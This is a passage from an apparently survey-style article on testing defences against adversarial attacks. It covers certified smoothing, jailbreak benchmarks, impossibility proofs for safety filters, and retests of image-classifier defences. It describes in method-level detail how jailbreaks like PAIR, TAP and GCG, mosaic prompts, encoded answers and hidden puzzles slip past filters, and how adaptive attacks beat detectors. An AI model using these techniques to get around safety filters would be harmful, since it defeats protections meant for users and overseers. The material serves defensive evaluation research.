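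Suppose σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. With two classes, the probability of the top class falls most for a classifier that divides the cloud with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, a change of length d lowers the probability from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, the probability falls to one half when d is 0.64, and beyond that point the other class can become more probable. A change of the same length lowers the probability no further for any other classifier, so the guarantee holds for any network and any method of attack. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities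 alone.

Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change one pixel value by 0.64 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 100 values by 0.064 each. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value changes by less than half a step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

The defender has to estimate pA by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on the ImageNet collection of photographs and left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The certificate shows that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct, so they counted only the images that g also classified correctly. They certified 49% of their ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. The larger radius needed heavier noise, which reduced accuracy on unattacked images to 44%.

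### From images to language

The basic difficulty is that Gaussian noise is not well defined for tokens, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes. A model's vocabulary is a numbered list, and token 501 may have nothing to do with token 500.

A defender can delete or replace pieces of text at random instead, but still has to decide which changes the certificate should cover, and there is no agreed set. Adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, and an attacker can also replace every word without changing the meaning. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that researchers studying jailbreaks almost always allow the attacker to use any input. They add that nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so it is also unclear what a proof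 should rule out.

Rando and colleagues mention that defending against jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than defending an image classifier, because the defence only has to prevent certain behaviour, whatever the context, while the classifier has to label every image correctly. But they note that even robustness to small pixel changes, which is easy to define, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

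Certificates for language are possible if the attacker is limited to a narrow enough set of changes. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defence against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request. Erase-and-check deletes up to a set number of tokens in every combination the threat model requires, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more than that number of tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so the attack can succeed only if the filter would have missed the original request by itself.

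The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request. Providing it can also take a lot of computation. If the attacker may have added up to three tokens anywhere in what is now a 100-token prompt, the filter has to check 166,751 versions of it. Each version is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake, and the defence did become less accurate on safe prompts as the number of deletions grew.

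### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing to jailbreaks. They had found that changing 10% of the characters in the string GCG adds to a harmful request could reduce the attack success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of each prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each copy, and sends all the copies to the model. A grader decides which answers are jailbroken, and the defence returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

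The certificate assumes that the attacker's string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if and only if at least k characters of the string change. Under this assumption, the defender can calculate α, the probability that a randomly altered copy gets a safe answer. The probability that SmoothLLM returns a safe answer is then

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

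where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the probability is 99.4%. With α = 0.3 it is only 15%, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting helps only if the random changes usually break the attack.

SmoothLLM's certificate is a much weaker guarantee than the one for images because it depends on a property of the string the attacker chooses. The service cannot check that property because it has no way to identify which part of a prompt, if any, is an attack. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, measure pA for the image they are classifying and assume nothing about the attack.

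Some attacks don't depend on an exact string of characters. PAIR, for example, rewrites requests in ordinary language, and a persuasive story still makes sense with a few typing errors. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on GPT-4 and on Vicuna, an open model.

Robey and colleagues also tested an attack designed for their defence, SmoothLLM. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM's random character changes do not provide, so they built a stand-in that applies the smoothing to tokens and has usable gradients. They optimised strings against the stand-in and then tried them on SmoothLLM. The strings worked no better than ones optimised against an undefended model. This is weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, because the stand-in may have been a poor copy of it.

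An attack that needs only the model's answers can target such a defence directly. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tests a newer smoothing defence against PAIR, an attack of this kind. PAIR's reported success rates against one version of the defence ranged from 4% to 40%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption itself and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, the attack success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero at some value of k. In one experiment with GCG strings, the curve that fitted the results was

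success rate = 0.165 × e^(−0.112k) + 0.043.

This gives a success rate of about 10% after ten changes, and the rate never falls below 4%. Some of the remaining successes may be grading errors. Robey and colleagues noticed that several graders count a reply as a jailbreak when the model only responds that the question is a jumble of unrelated words.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra loosen the assumption so that an attack may still work with probability ε after k or more changes. They estimate ε from tests, so the experiment above would give ε = 0.10 for k = 10. This makes the certificate more realistic, but it covers only attacks as fragile as the ones they measured. Their threat model excludes an attacker who adapts to the defence, for example by searching for strings that survive random changes.

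SmoothLLM also has drawbacks in normal use, because it runs the model N times for each request and the altered characters make harmless questions harder for the model to understand. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies of each question and 5% of the characters changed.

### Filters that judge meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that filters face limits that better training cannot remove. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem shows that if a policy permits some program behaviours and forbids others, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted. A filter therefore cannot identify all malicious programs without also making mistakes on harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly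 apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, generalise the argument to a model that they assume can produce any finite text. Under this assumption, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but generally not for a policy that depends on what any program in the text would do when run. When no such algorithm exists, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

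A different argument by Glukhov and colleagues applies even when answers have a maximum length. It has three premises:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes, and give its answer in that code.
- The filter sees only the answer, and does not know which codes the user can reverse.
- A harmful text is still forbidden in coded form if the user can decode it.

For any permitted answer and any forbidden one, some reversible code turns the forbidden answer into the permitted one, so a consistent filter would have to block the permitted answer as well. Such a filter must therefore either block everything or allow everything.

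The result rests on demanding premises. Attackers need a code that works on text they have not seen, because one that simply swaps a recipe for a weather report is no use to someone who does not already have the recipe. The model must also be able to apply the code without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues note that the result does not cover filters that read the request along with the answer. Anthropic's newer filters read both.

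Their argument about "mosaic prompts" is harder to get around. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment, but each of its functions can have legitimate uses. A user could ask for the functions in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. If each part is permitted and the user knows how to combine them, no filter that judges each conversation separately can prevent the user from getting the forbidden whole.

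Glukhov and colleagues consider an extreme case of this, in which the filter allows only two answers. The user lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and gets the model to spell out a forbidden text one bit per conversation. A 1,000-character text, at eight bits per character, would take 8,000 conversations. The model would also have to compose exactly the same hidden text each time, and the input filter would have to let the strange instructions through.

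In more realistic cases, the danger depends on how much the user already knows. Someone who could assemble working ransomware from separate functions may not need much help writing them. But someone who understands the overall plan and lacks one difficult component could gain a lot from a single innocent-looking answer.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Developers usually want such filters because one as large as the model would be expensive to run and might itself need protection.

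The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the proof's version, the solver has to square a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. Someone who knows the two prime factors of n can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that there is no shortcut without them, but have not proved it.

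Ball and colleagues prove that, for some model and some way of writing harmful prompts, no filter much faster than the model can reliably distinguish those prompts from harmless ones. Each harmful prompt looks ordinary, but its wording hides a puzzle and an encrypted instruction. The model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the instruction and follow it, but the filter does not. The model is built from an existing one and behaves like it on nearly all ordinary prompts. The proof assumes that the puzzle is secure and that ordinary, harmless prompts vary enough to hide information in their wording.

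The theorem proves only that a model with this weakness exists, not that every model has it. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may look contrived, because they built the decoding procedure into it. However, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that the gap in computing power between filter and model also creates weaknesses in unmodified commercial systems.

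The prompt theorem does not apply to output filters or activation probes. In the construction, the model answers the hidden instruction in plain language, so an output filter could still detect that the answer is harmful. Activation probes can monitor the model's computation after the model has decoded the instruction.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It relies on the same assumption about puzzles and applies to any model with sufficiently varied answers. For any such model, there exist a second model and a measure of harm by which the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. Neither the models nor the filter can access the measure of harm when they run.

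Here the researchers construct both the model and the measure of harm, and define an answer as harmful if it contains a particular hidden puzzle. This definition seems to describe most misuse poorly. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, have to be usable by the person who receives them, and that person cannot solve an intractable puzzle. The definition fits better when the harm lies in distant consequences, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients.

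They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorems support this in the sense that no such filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible model. The theorems do not show that a filter on a particular model will fail often, or that an attacker would have the resources to defeat it.

### Imperfect filters

Amer and colleagues state that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error rate. A filter might be wrong about infinitely many texts that no user will ever request and no model is likely to write. They note that computer scientists proved long ago that no algorithm can identify every computer virus. People still use antivirus software because it stops many viruses and makes criminals work harder on the rest.

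A filter that forces someone to use thousands of conversations instead of one leaves the attacks in these proofs possible, but may make them too slow or too conspicuous to be worthwhile. Glukhov and colleagues agree that machine-learning filters can make attacks harder. They recommend adding ordinary security measures, such as monitoring across conversations and limits on what each user can access.

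No filter can work out in advance what every program will do, but a separate monitor can watch a program as it runs and stop it before it takes a forbidden action. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can enforce a rule perfectly if an algorithm can recognise a violation from the actions so far. For example, it could enforce a rule against deleting files, provided it sees every action and can stop it in time. This would help against prompt injection of an agent, but not against a jailbreak where the harm comes from what the user reads.

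For rules about the meaning or effects of text, Amer and colleagues advise policymakers to specify an acceptable error rate, along with the pattern of use and the kind of attacker for which it should hold. They advise against demanding that a system never produce a forbidden answer.

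## Tests with fixed sets of attacks

The easiest way to test a defence is to run attacks that already exist. A static attack set is a collection of attacks that the tester fixes beforehand and does not change in response to the defence. Testers run the same attacks on every model, so they can compare models and repeat the test after each update. Real attackers, however, change their methods when a defence stops them.

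### From harmful goals to a score

A static benchmark starts with a list of harmful goals, such as getting a program that steals passwords. Testers apply one or more attacks to each goal, send the resulting prompts to the target model, and have a grader label the answers. The score is usually the attack success rate.

Some benchmarks store finished prompts, while others store attack programs, such as PAIR, which write new prompts for each model. These programs respond to the model's answers, but if they get no feedback from a filter, the test of that filter is still static.

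HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, are public benchmarks for comparing jailbreaks on a common set of goals. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that both focus more on how well attacks work than on defences. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used HarmBench as one of five safety tests that they ran on 24 models.

Researchers were still taking goals from both benchmarks in 2026. The networking company Cisco (2026) lists HarmBench among the widely used safety benchmarks, but objects that it allows the attacker only one message, so it does not test attacks that work towards a harmful answer over a whole conversation. Some newer comparisons use neither benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines five other tests, including Fortress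 and OR-Bench.

### The resilience gap

A model that answers a disguised request might have answered the plain one too. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, therefore tests each model with and without attacks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. Testers first send the model 1,200 plain requests in 12 categories of harm, and a grader labels each answer as safe or unsafe. A program then rewrites every request with each of a fixed set of attack tactics, such as role-play and translation, and the same grader labels the new answers. The main result is

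resilience gap = safe rate without attacks − safe rate under attack.

In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the average safe rate of 39 text models fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. MLCommons also converts safe rates into five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Twenty-nine models fell by one grade and six by two. All the models had downloadable weights, and MLCommons did not name them.

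A small gap can mean that a model resists attacks or that it was already unsafe without them. Requests for sexual content had the smallest gap of any category, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest safe rate under attack, at 52.9%. Like an attack success rate, the gap has to be read alongside a false refusal rate.

The gap depends heavily on which tactics are tested. Goel and colleagues weighted every tactic equally, although two of them lowered safe rates a great deal and another had almost no effect. Adding more weak tactics would make every model look more resilient, but an attacker would use the strong ones. Goel and colleagues caution that their score does not measure risk, because a real attacker needs to succeed only once.

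The grader's errors are a further problem. Goel and colleagues checked it on 921 labelled examples after applying the attacks to them. It missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Its false alarm rate was probably lower on plain requests, since it flagged only 20.1% of all answers to them. Using the same grader for both halves of the test therefore does not cancel out its errors. If its false alarm rate rose from 10% on plain requests to 29.7% under attack, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still have a resilience gap of 19.7 points.

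MLCommons said in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* that it planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. In February 2026 it instead published a system for classifying attacks, which it said was not a benchmark release. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that nobody had yet checked the grader separately on each type of attack, so the results could not support strong claims about robustness. In June 2026 MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

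### Putting filters into the test

Many jailbreak studies attack a model without the filters that would surround it in a commercial service. Xin and colleagues measured how much difference these filters make. They merged the harmful requests from five public datasets, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and removed any that repeated the meaning of another. They then paired each of the remaining 417 with a harmless request on the same topic.

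They ran ten published attacks, though not every attack on every model:

- AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and one called Adaptive, which search for effective wording or train a model to write it
- PAIR and TAP, which have a second model rewrite the request
- ReNeLLM, DeepInception and DrAttack, which bury the request in a story or split it into parts
- CodeChameleon, which turns the request into a coded programming task
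- Crescendo, which escalates over several messages

The targets were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. GPT-4 graded the answers.

Xin and colleagues then ran six filters on the prompts and answers, though one of them, GradSafe, can check only prompts. The table gives each filter's results on the plain requests, before they were disguised.

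| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a filter | 99% | 14% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak they tested. This holds even without PromptGuard, which caught every jailbreak because it flagged every request, harmful or not. In every combination of attack and model, o3 missed at most 9% of the attempts.

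The other filters were less consistent. LlamaGuard missed between 0% and 48% of attempts, depending on the attack and the model, and OpenAI's moderation service missed between 0% and 81%. The service did worst on CodeChameleon, where it flagged at most 10% of the coded prompts.

A company has to choose its filters before it knows which attack is coming. It could run several and block whatever any of them flags, but then it would also block every harmless request that any of them flags by mistake. OpenAI's moderation service, LlamaGuard and o3 together would block between 14% and 25% of the harmless requests in this study, depending on how far their errors overlap. These requests were on topics close to those of harmful ones, such as the history of bomb technology, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be much lower. The o3 filter also took about seven seconds per conversation.

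The percentages of missed attempts are not attack success rates, because they include attempts that the model itself refused. Without a filter, AutoDAN succeeded against Llama 2 in 17% of cases. OpenAI's moderation service missed 57% of AutoDAN's attempts, but the success rate with that filter in place can't be higher than 17%. To find the actual rate, a tester has to count the attacks that both get past the filter and draw a harmful answer from the model. Of every 100 DrAttack prompts sent to Mistral-7B, 67 succeeded without a filter. LlamaGuard flagged 52 of those 67 before they reached the model, so at most 15 would have succeeded on a service that used it.

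Leaving filters out of a test can also make the wrong attack look most dangerous. Against Mistral-7B with no filter, the Adaptive attack succeeded 99% of the time and ReNeLLM 85%. OpenAI's moderation service caught every Adaptive prompt, so that attack would have failed against a model guarded by the service, but it missed 25% of the ReNeLLM attempts.

Filters matter only where the attacker has to face them. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs downloadable models without safety classifiers, as an attacker could. The scores therefore reflect what attackers would face in practice and do not show which developer better trained its model to refuse.

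None of the ten attacks, including the one called Adaptive, was designed against these filters. In a small experiment, Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it kept searching until an answer also got past OpenAI's moderation service. Its success rate against the guarded Mistral-7B rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of search rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. The filter stopped most TAP attacks in the static test, but this protection largely depended on the attacker ignoring the filter.

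### FAR.AI's layered pipeline

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open-source defence with separate input and output filters so that researchers could study a layered system like those of commercial developers. The defence protects Qwen3-14B. Its best version used Gemma 2, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, for both filters. McKenzie and colleagues gave Gemma 2 only instructions and a few worked examples, without training it for the task, but it still did better overall than ShieldGemma, a specialised filter that Google had trained from the same base model.

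Unlike Anthropic's newer filters, their output filter reads the answer without the request, so text in the request that fooled the input filter cannot directly fool the output filter.

The tests used three existing attacks: Best-of-N, ReNeLLM and PAP, which rephrases requests using persuasion techniques. Each attack got several attempts per goal (40 for PAP) and succeeded if the grader gave at least one answer the highest possible harm score.

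On ClearHarm, a dataset of requests with no legitimate use, all three attacks had a 0% success rate against the Gemma 2 pipeline, but PAP had some success on StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 harmful requests. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, attributes this to the many StrongREJECT questions that also have innocent uses, which PAP can rephrase to look harmless.

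McKenzie and colleagues set the filters' thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of a set of harmless queries. They acknowledge that this rate is far too high for most real services and favours the defence. At a rate closer to the 0.1% that Anthropic used to compare its own filters, the Gemma 2 filters would have caught fewer attacks. Even at the 15% rate, an attack designed for the layers did much better, succeeding on 71% of ClearHarm.

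### How a good score can mislead

A static test often contains attacks much like those the developer used in training. Suppose someone collects 500 role-play jailbreaks made from one template, trains a filter on 400 and tests it on the other 100. The filter may catch all 100 because it has learned the template's opening sentence. Removing exact duplicates does not help, because every prompt contains a different request. Using two separately published datasets may not help either, since they can overlap. Maple and colleagues add that well-known styles such as role-play dominate informal collections, while less visible methods are underrepresented. A defence can therefore score highly by handling the familiar styles well.

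Once a jailbreak is public, developers can also add it to the training data or block its typical wording, and the benchmark score improves even if a slightly different version still works. To limit this, MLCommons does not publish its attacks or name the papers they came from, although the plain requests behind them are public. The security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Secrecy makes a test harder to prepare for but also harder for outsiders to check. Maple and colleagues suggest giving qualified auditors controlled access.

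Old attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Goel and colleagues found that with all but one of their tactics, at least one model gave fewer unsafe answers than it did to the plain requests. They suggest that disguising the requests sometimes confused the model. A model that failed to understand such attacks would score well on a test made up of them.

Another source of error is choosing a threshold, or a whole filter, by its results on the test set. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter on the same 100 attacks. Each version has a true miss rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. By luck, the best of the 20 will miss only about five attacks on average, so if the developer picks that version and reports its score, the reported miss rate will be about half the true rate. Versions that differ only in their threshold make similar errors, so the effect would be smaller,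 but it would still make the defence look better than it is.

The remedy is to choose the version and threshold on one set of data and measure the result on another. McKenzie and colleagues set their thresholds using only harmless queries, so they did not tune them to the attacks.

### Holding out whole attack families

A test of how well a defence handles unfamiliar attacks should use kinds of attack that the defence was not trained on. A tester can leave a whole family of attacks out of training, such as every attack that uses a cipher, and test on that family alone. The tester can then repeat this for each family.

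In this invented example, a developer has 200 attacks from each of five families. In the ordinary test, the developer trains the filter on 160 attacks from each family, and the tester tests it on the other 40 from each. In the held-out test, the developer trains the filter on four families, and the tester tests it on the fifth.

| Attack family | Caught in the ordinary test | Caught when the family is held out |
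|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 98% | 80% |
| Persuasion | 95% | 70% |
| Less common languages | 99% | 65% |
| Ciphers | 98% | 15% |
| Random-looking strings | 100% | 90% |
| Average | 98% | 64% |

The ordinary test suggests that 2% of attacks get through. The held-out test suggests 36% for an unfamiliar family, and 85% if that family differs from ciphers as much as ciphers differed from the other four families. Attackers can look for the attacks that work best, so the highest success rate matters at least as much as the average.

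The average is also very uncertain. To predict how the filter will handle a new family, the developer has only five observations, not 1,000. The usual 95% interval for the average of these five results runs from 28% to 100%. The developer would need to test more families to narrow it much, because testing more ciphers would barely help. Even this interval assumes that the five families are a random sample of those attackers might use, but they are only the ones researchers already know.

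The method works only if the families are separate. If some of the role-play prompts also contain coded text, the filter will have been trained on coded text after all. Maple and colleagues propose sorting attacks by how they manipulate the model, with rules that put each prompt in exactly one category. Their system covers attacks in a single English message, but not longer conversations or prompt injection.

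A developer should still train the final filter on all five families, since there is no reason to release a filter that was never trained on ciphers. The held-out results then estimate how well the filter would do against a sixth family. They are no longer a fair estimate once the developer has used them to redesign the filter, because the held-out families have then influenced the design. If a language model's original training data included descriptions of ciphers, removing ciphers from its safety training does not make them entirely new to the model.

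### What static tests are good for

Static tests are good for catching regressions, where an update makes something worse. Suppose the old version of a model blocks 950 of 1,000 stored attacks and the new one blocks 940. If ten attacks have started to work and none has stopped working, the change is probably real. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all ten would go the same way only once in 512 tests. But if 45 attacks have started to work and 35 have stopped, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in ten. Both calculations assume that the attacks are not near copies of each other.

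Cisco suggests publishing success rates for each family of attacks with every model release, and holding back a release if the results for the most important attacks get worse. Separate results help because an overall average can hide a new weakness to ciphers if the model has improved against role-play. They also guard against a problem Maple and colleagues describe, in which a model seems to improve only because the mix of attacks has changed.

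Fixed attacks also allow a fair comparison between models, as long as the testers use the same grader and report false refusals. These tests do not measure how much an attacker would have to spend to break each model, which is the basis of the ranking in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

A static test is a quick first check for a new defence. At the speeds Xin and colleagues measured, LlamaGuard could check one attack on each of their 417 goals in about 12 seconds, once the prompts and answers existed. The o3 filter would need about 50 minutes and cost $4. McKenzie and colleagues found that many pipelines built from existing open filters did badly against three simple attacks, so there was little need to design a better attack before rejecting them. Passing a static test is much weaker evidence than failing one, since several defences with excellent static scores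 later failed against attacks designed for them.

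## Adversarially trained image classifiers and the lessons of retesting them

Work on image classifiers taught researchers that static tests can prove little. Between 2017 and 2020, a few overlapping teams retested about thirty published methods for resisting or detecting adversarial examples. They used attacks designed for each method, and most of the methods failed. Much of today's testing practice comes from those retests.

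### Ten detectors

By 2017, many researchers had turned from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven papers.

Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors against an attacker who did not know that a detector existed. Six still did much worse than their developers had reported, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector was a small network that read the classifier's inner layers, much as an activation probe does. It caught 99% of the examples that weak attacks produced. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

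An attacker who knew how this detector worked could evade it completely. Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and the detector as a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". They ran an ordinary gradient attack to make the combined classifier label each image as a particular wrong class, such as "truck". Any image that succeeded had also evaded the detector, since the combined classifier would otherwise have labeled it "adversarial". The attack had to change each image about a third more than without the detector, but people still could not see the difference.

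Another detector relied on a statistical difference between real and attacked images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in the real images but tend to be altered slightly by attacks. They found no such difference in colour photographs.

The most resistant detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off, and flagged images whose classification was unstable. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They found that the attack's objective was hard to optimise, replaced it with one that averaged over several random versions of the network, and succeeded 98% of the time. On colour photographs, the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but they were still invisible. If they had stopped after the first attack, Carlini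 and Wagner would have greatly overestimated this detector.

### Obfuscated gradients

Most of these attacks follow the gradient. A defence can stop them by making the classifier label more of the altered images correctly, or merely by making the gradient useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design has the second effect.

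Suppose a classifier labels an image as a cat if its cat score is above 0.5, and the score is 1 − x, where x is the brightness of one pixel. At x = 0.42 the score is 0.58. The score's slope is −1, so an attacker knows to raise x, and the label changes once x reaches 0.5.

Now the developer adds a step that rounds x to two decimal places before the classifier computes the score. The score is 0.58 at x = 0.42, and also at 0.419 and 0.421. The slope is zero, so a gradient attack can't use it to choose which way to change x. But x = 0.51 still gives a score of 0.49 and the wrong label, so rounding has removed the slope without removing the adversarial example.

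An attacker can recover the slope by comparing points that are further apart. The score is 0.60 at x = 0.40 and 0.56 at x = 0.44, which gives a slope of −0.04/0.04 = −1. The attacker can also include the rounding when computing the score but ignore it when computing the slope, because rounding hardly changes x. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It can work whenever a smooth function approximates the step that blocks the gradient.

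Randomness can also obscure the gradient. If a defence resizes each image at random, the gradient changes from run to run, and an attacker who computes it only once may move in the wrong direction. Averaging it over several runs at every step solves this. A third cause is a long chain of computations. If each of 50 computations halves the gradient, only about 10^−15 of it is left, too little to guide a search.

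Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers had argued, without a formal proof, that each would hold against an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly. For example, one defence resized images at random. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging over the random choices.

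The two remaining defences were both forms of adversarial training. One was the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues, whose network still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for this defence. Their gradient attacks worked on some images and failed on others, which suggests that the gradient was still usable and that the network had learned to classify many of the attacked images correctly.

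Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used to find its training examples. Another team combined it with an encoding that turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. They trained the network against a gradient attack adapted to the encoding and reported 80% accuracy against that same attack. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what min-max training achieved without the encoding. The training attack had been too weak to find the examples the network most needed to learn from.

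Retesting did not refute the claims made for the other adversarially trained defence, mainly because those claims were modest. The defence classified about 15% of attacked images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to half the usual amount, while min-max training achieved more than 70% under the same limit. A retest that fails to refute a claim therefore does not show that the defence is strong.

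### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Developers responded to these retests by running adaptive attacks of their own. Almost none did so in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, although most of the defences had already faced adaptive attacks. This shows that peer review and an adaptive test by the developers were not enough to rule out serious mistakes. It does not give a failure rate for all defences, because the thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas.

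The table shows five of the retests on CIFAR-10. Accuracy is the share of attacked images that the classifier still labelled correctly.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy in the retest | Main flaw in the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks trained to disagree | 48% | 0% | The search stopped after ten steps |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% | No gradient-free attack worked directly on the network |
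| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Numerical errors spoiled the gradient |
| Mixing each image with others at random | 57% | 44% | The attack averaged failed examples instead of gradients |
| Deleting and reconstructing pixels, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | The attack did not average over the randomness |

Breaking the first of these defences took almost no new ideas. Tripling the size of each search step reduced its accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps the accuracy was 20%, and with 250 it was 10%. Repeating the attack from three random starting points reduced it to 7%, and a different kind of attack succeeded on the remaining images.

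The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations survive, so the network's scores change abruptly and the local gradient is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at each step to find a general direction for the attack. Adding this defence to adversarial training left the network far less robust than adversarial training alone.

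Some mistakes were much subtler. One defence used a detector for each class, and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that its developers "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected it to survive. But the developers' attack could change each image only by a limited amount, and it used part of that change to fool detectors that did not matter. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and attacked only that class's detector, which reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

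Another defence was so random that it mislabelled 5–10% of unaltered images. An attacker could beat it by sending the same image repeatedly until the defence mislabelled it.

Tramèr and colleagues used only existing attack tools, and concluded that the failures came from how developers had used them. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, so they argue that each defence needs its own adaptive attack. They allow that some of the ideas behind the defences might help in another form. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the thirteenth did not reply.

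Published code made this retesting much easier. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the developers had not released the code. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they tested, either publicly or on request.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

As long as each team chose its own attack and settings, two reported accuracies could differ because one attack was weaker. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to give every defence the same test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

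- two gradient searches that adjust their own step size, each with a different measure of loss
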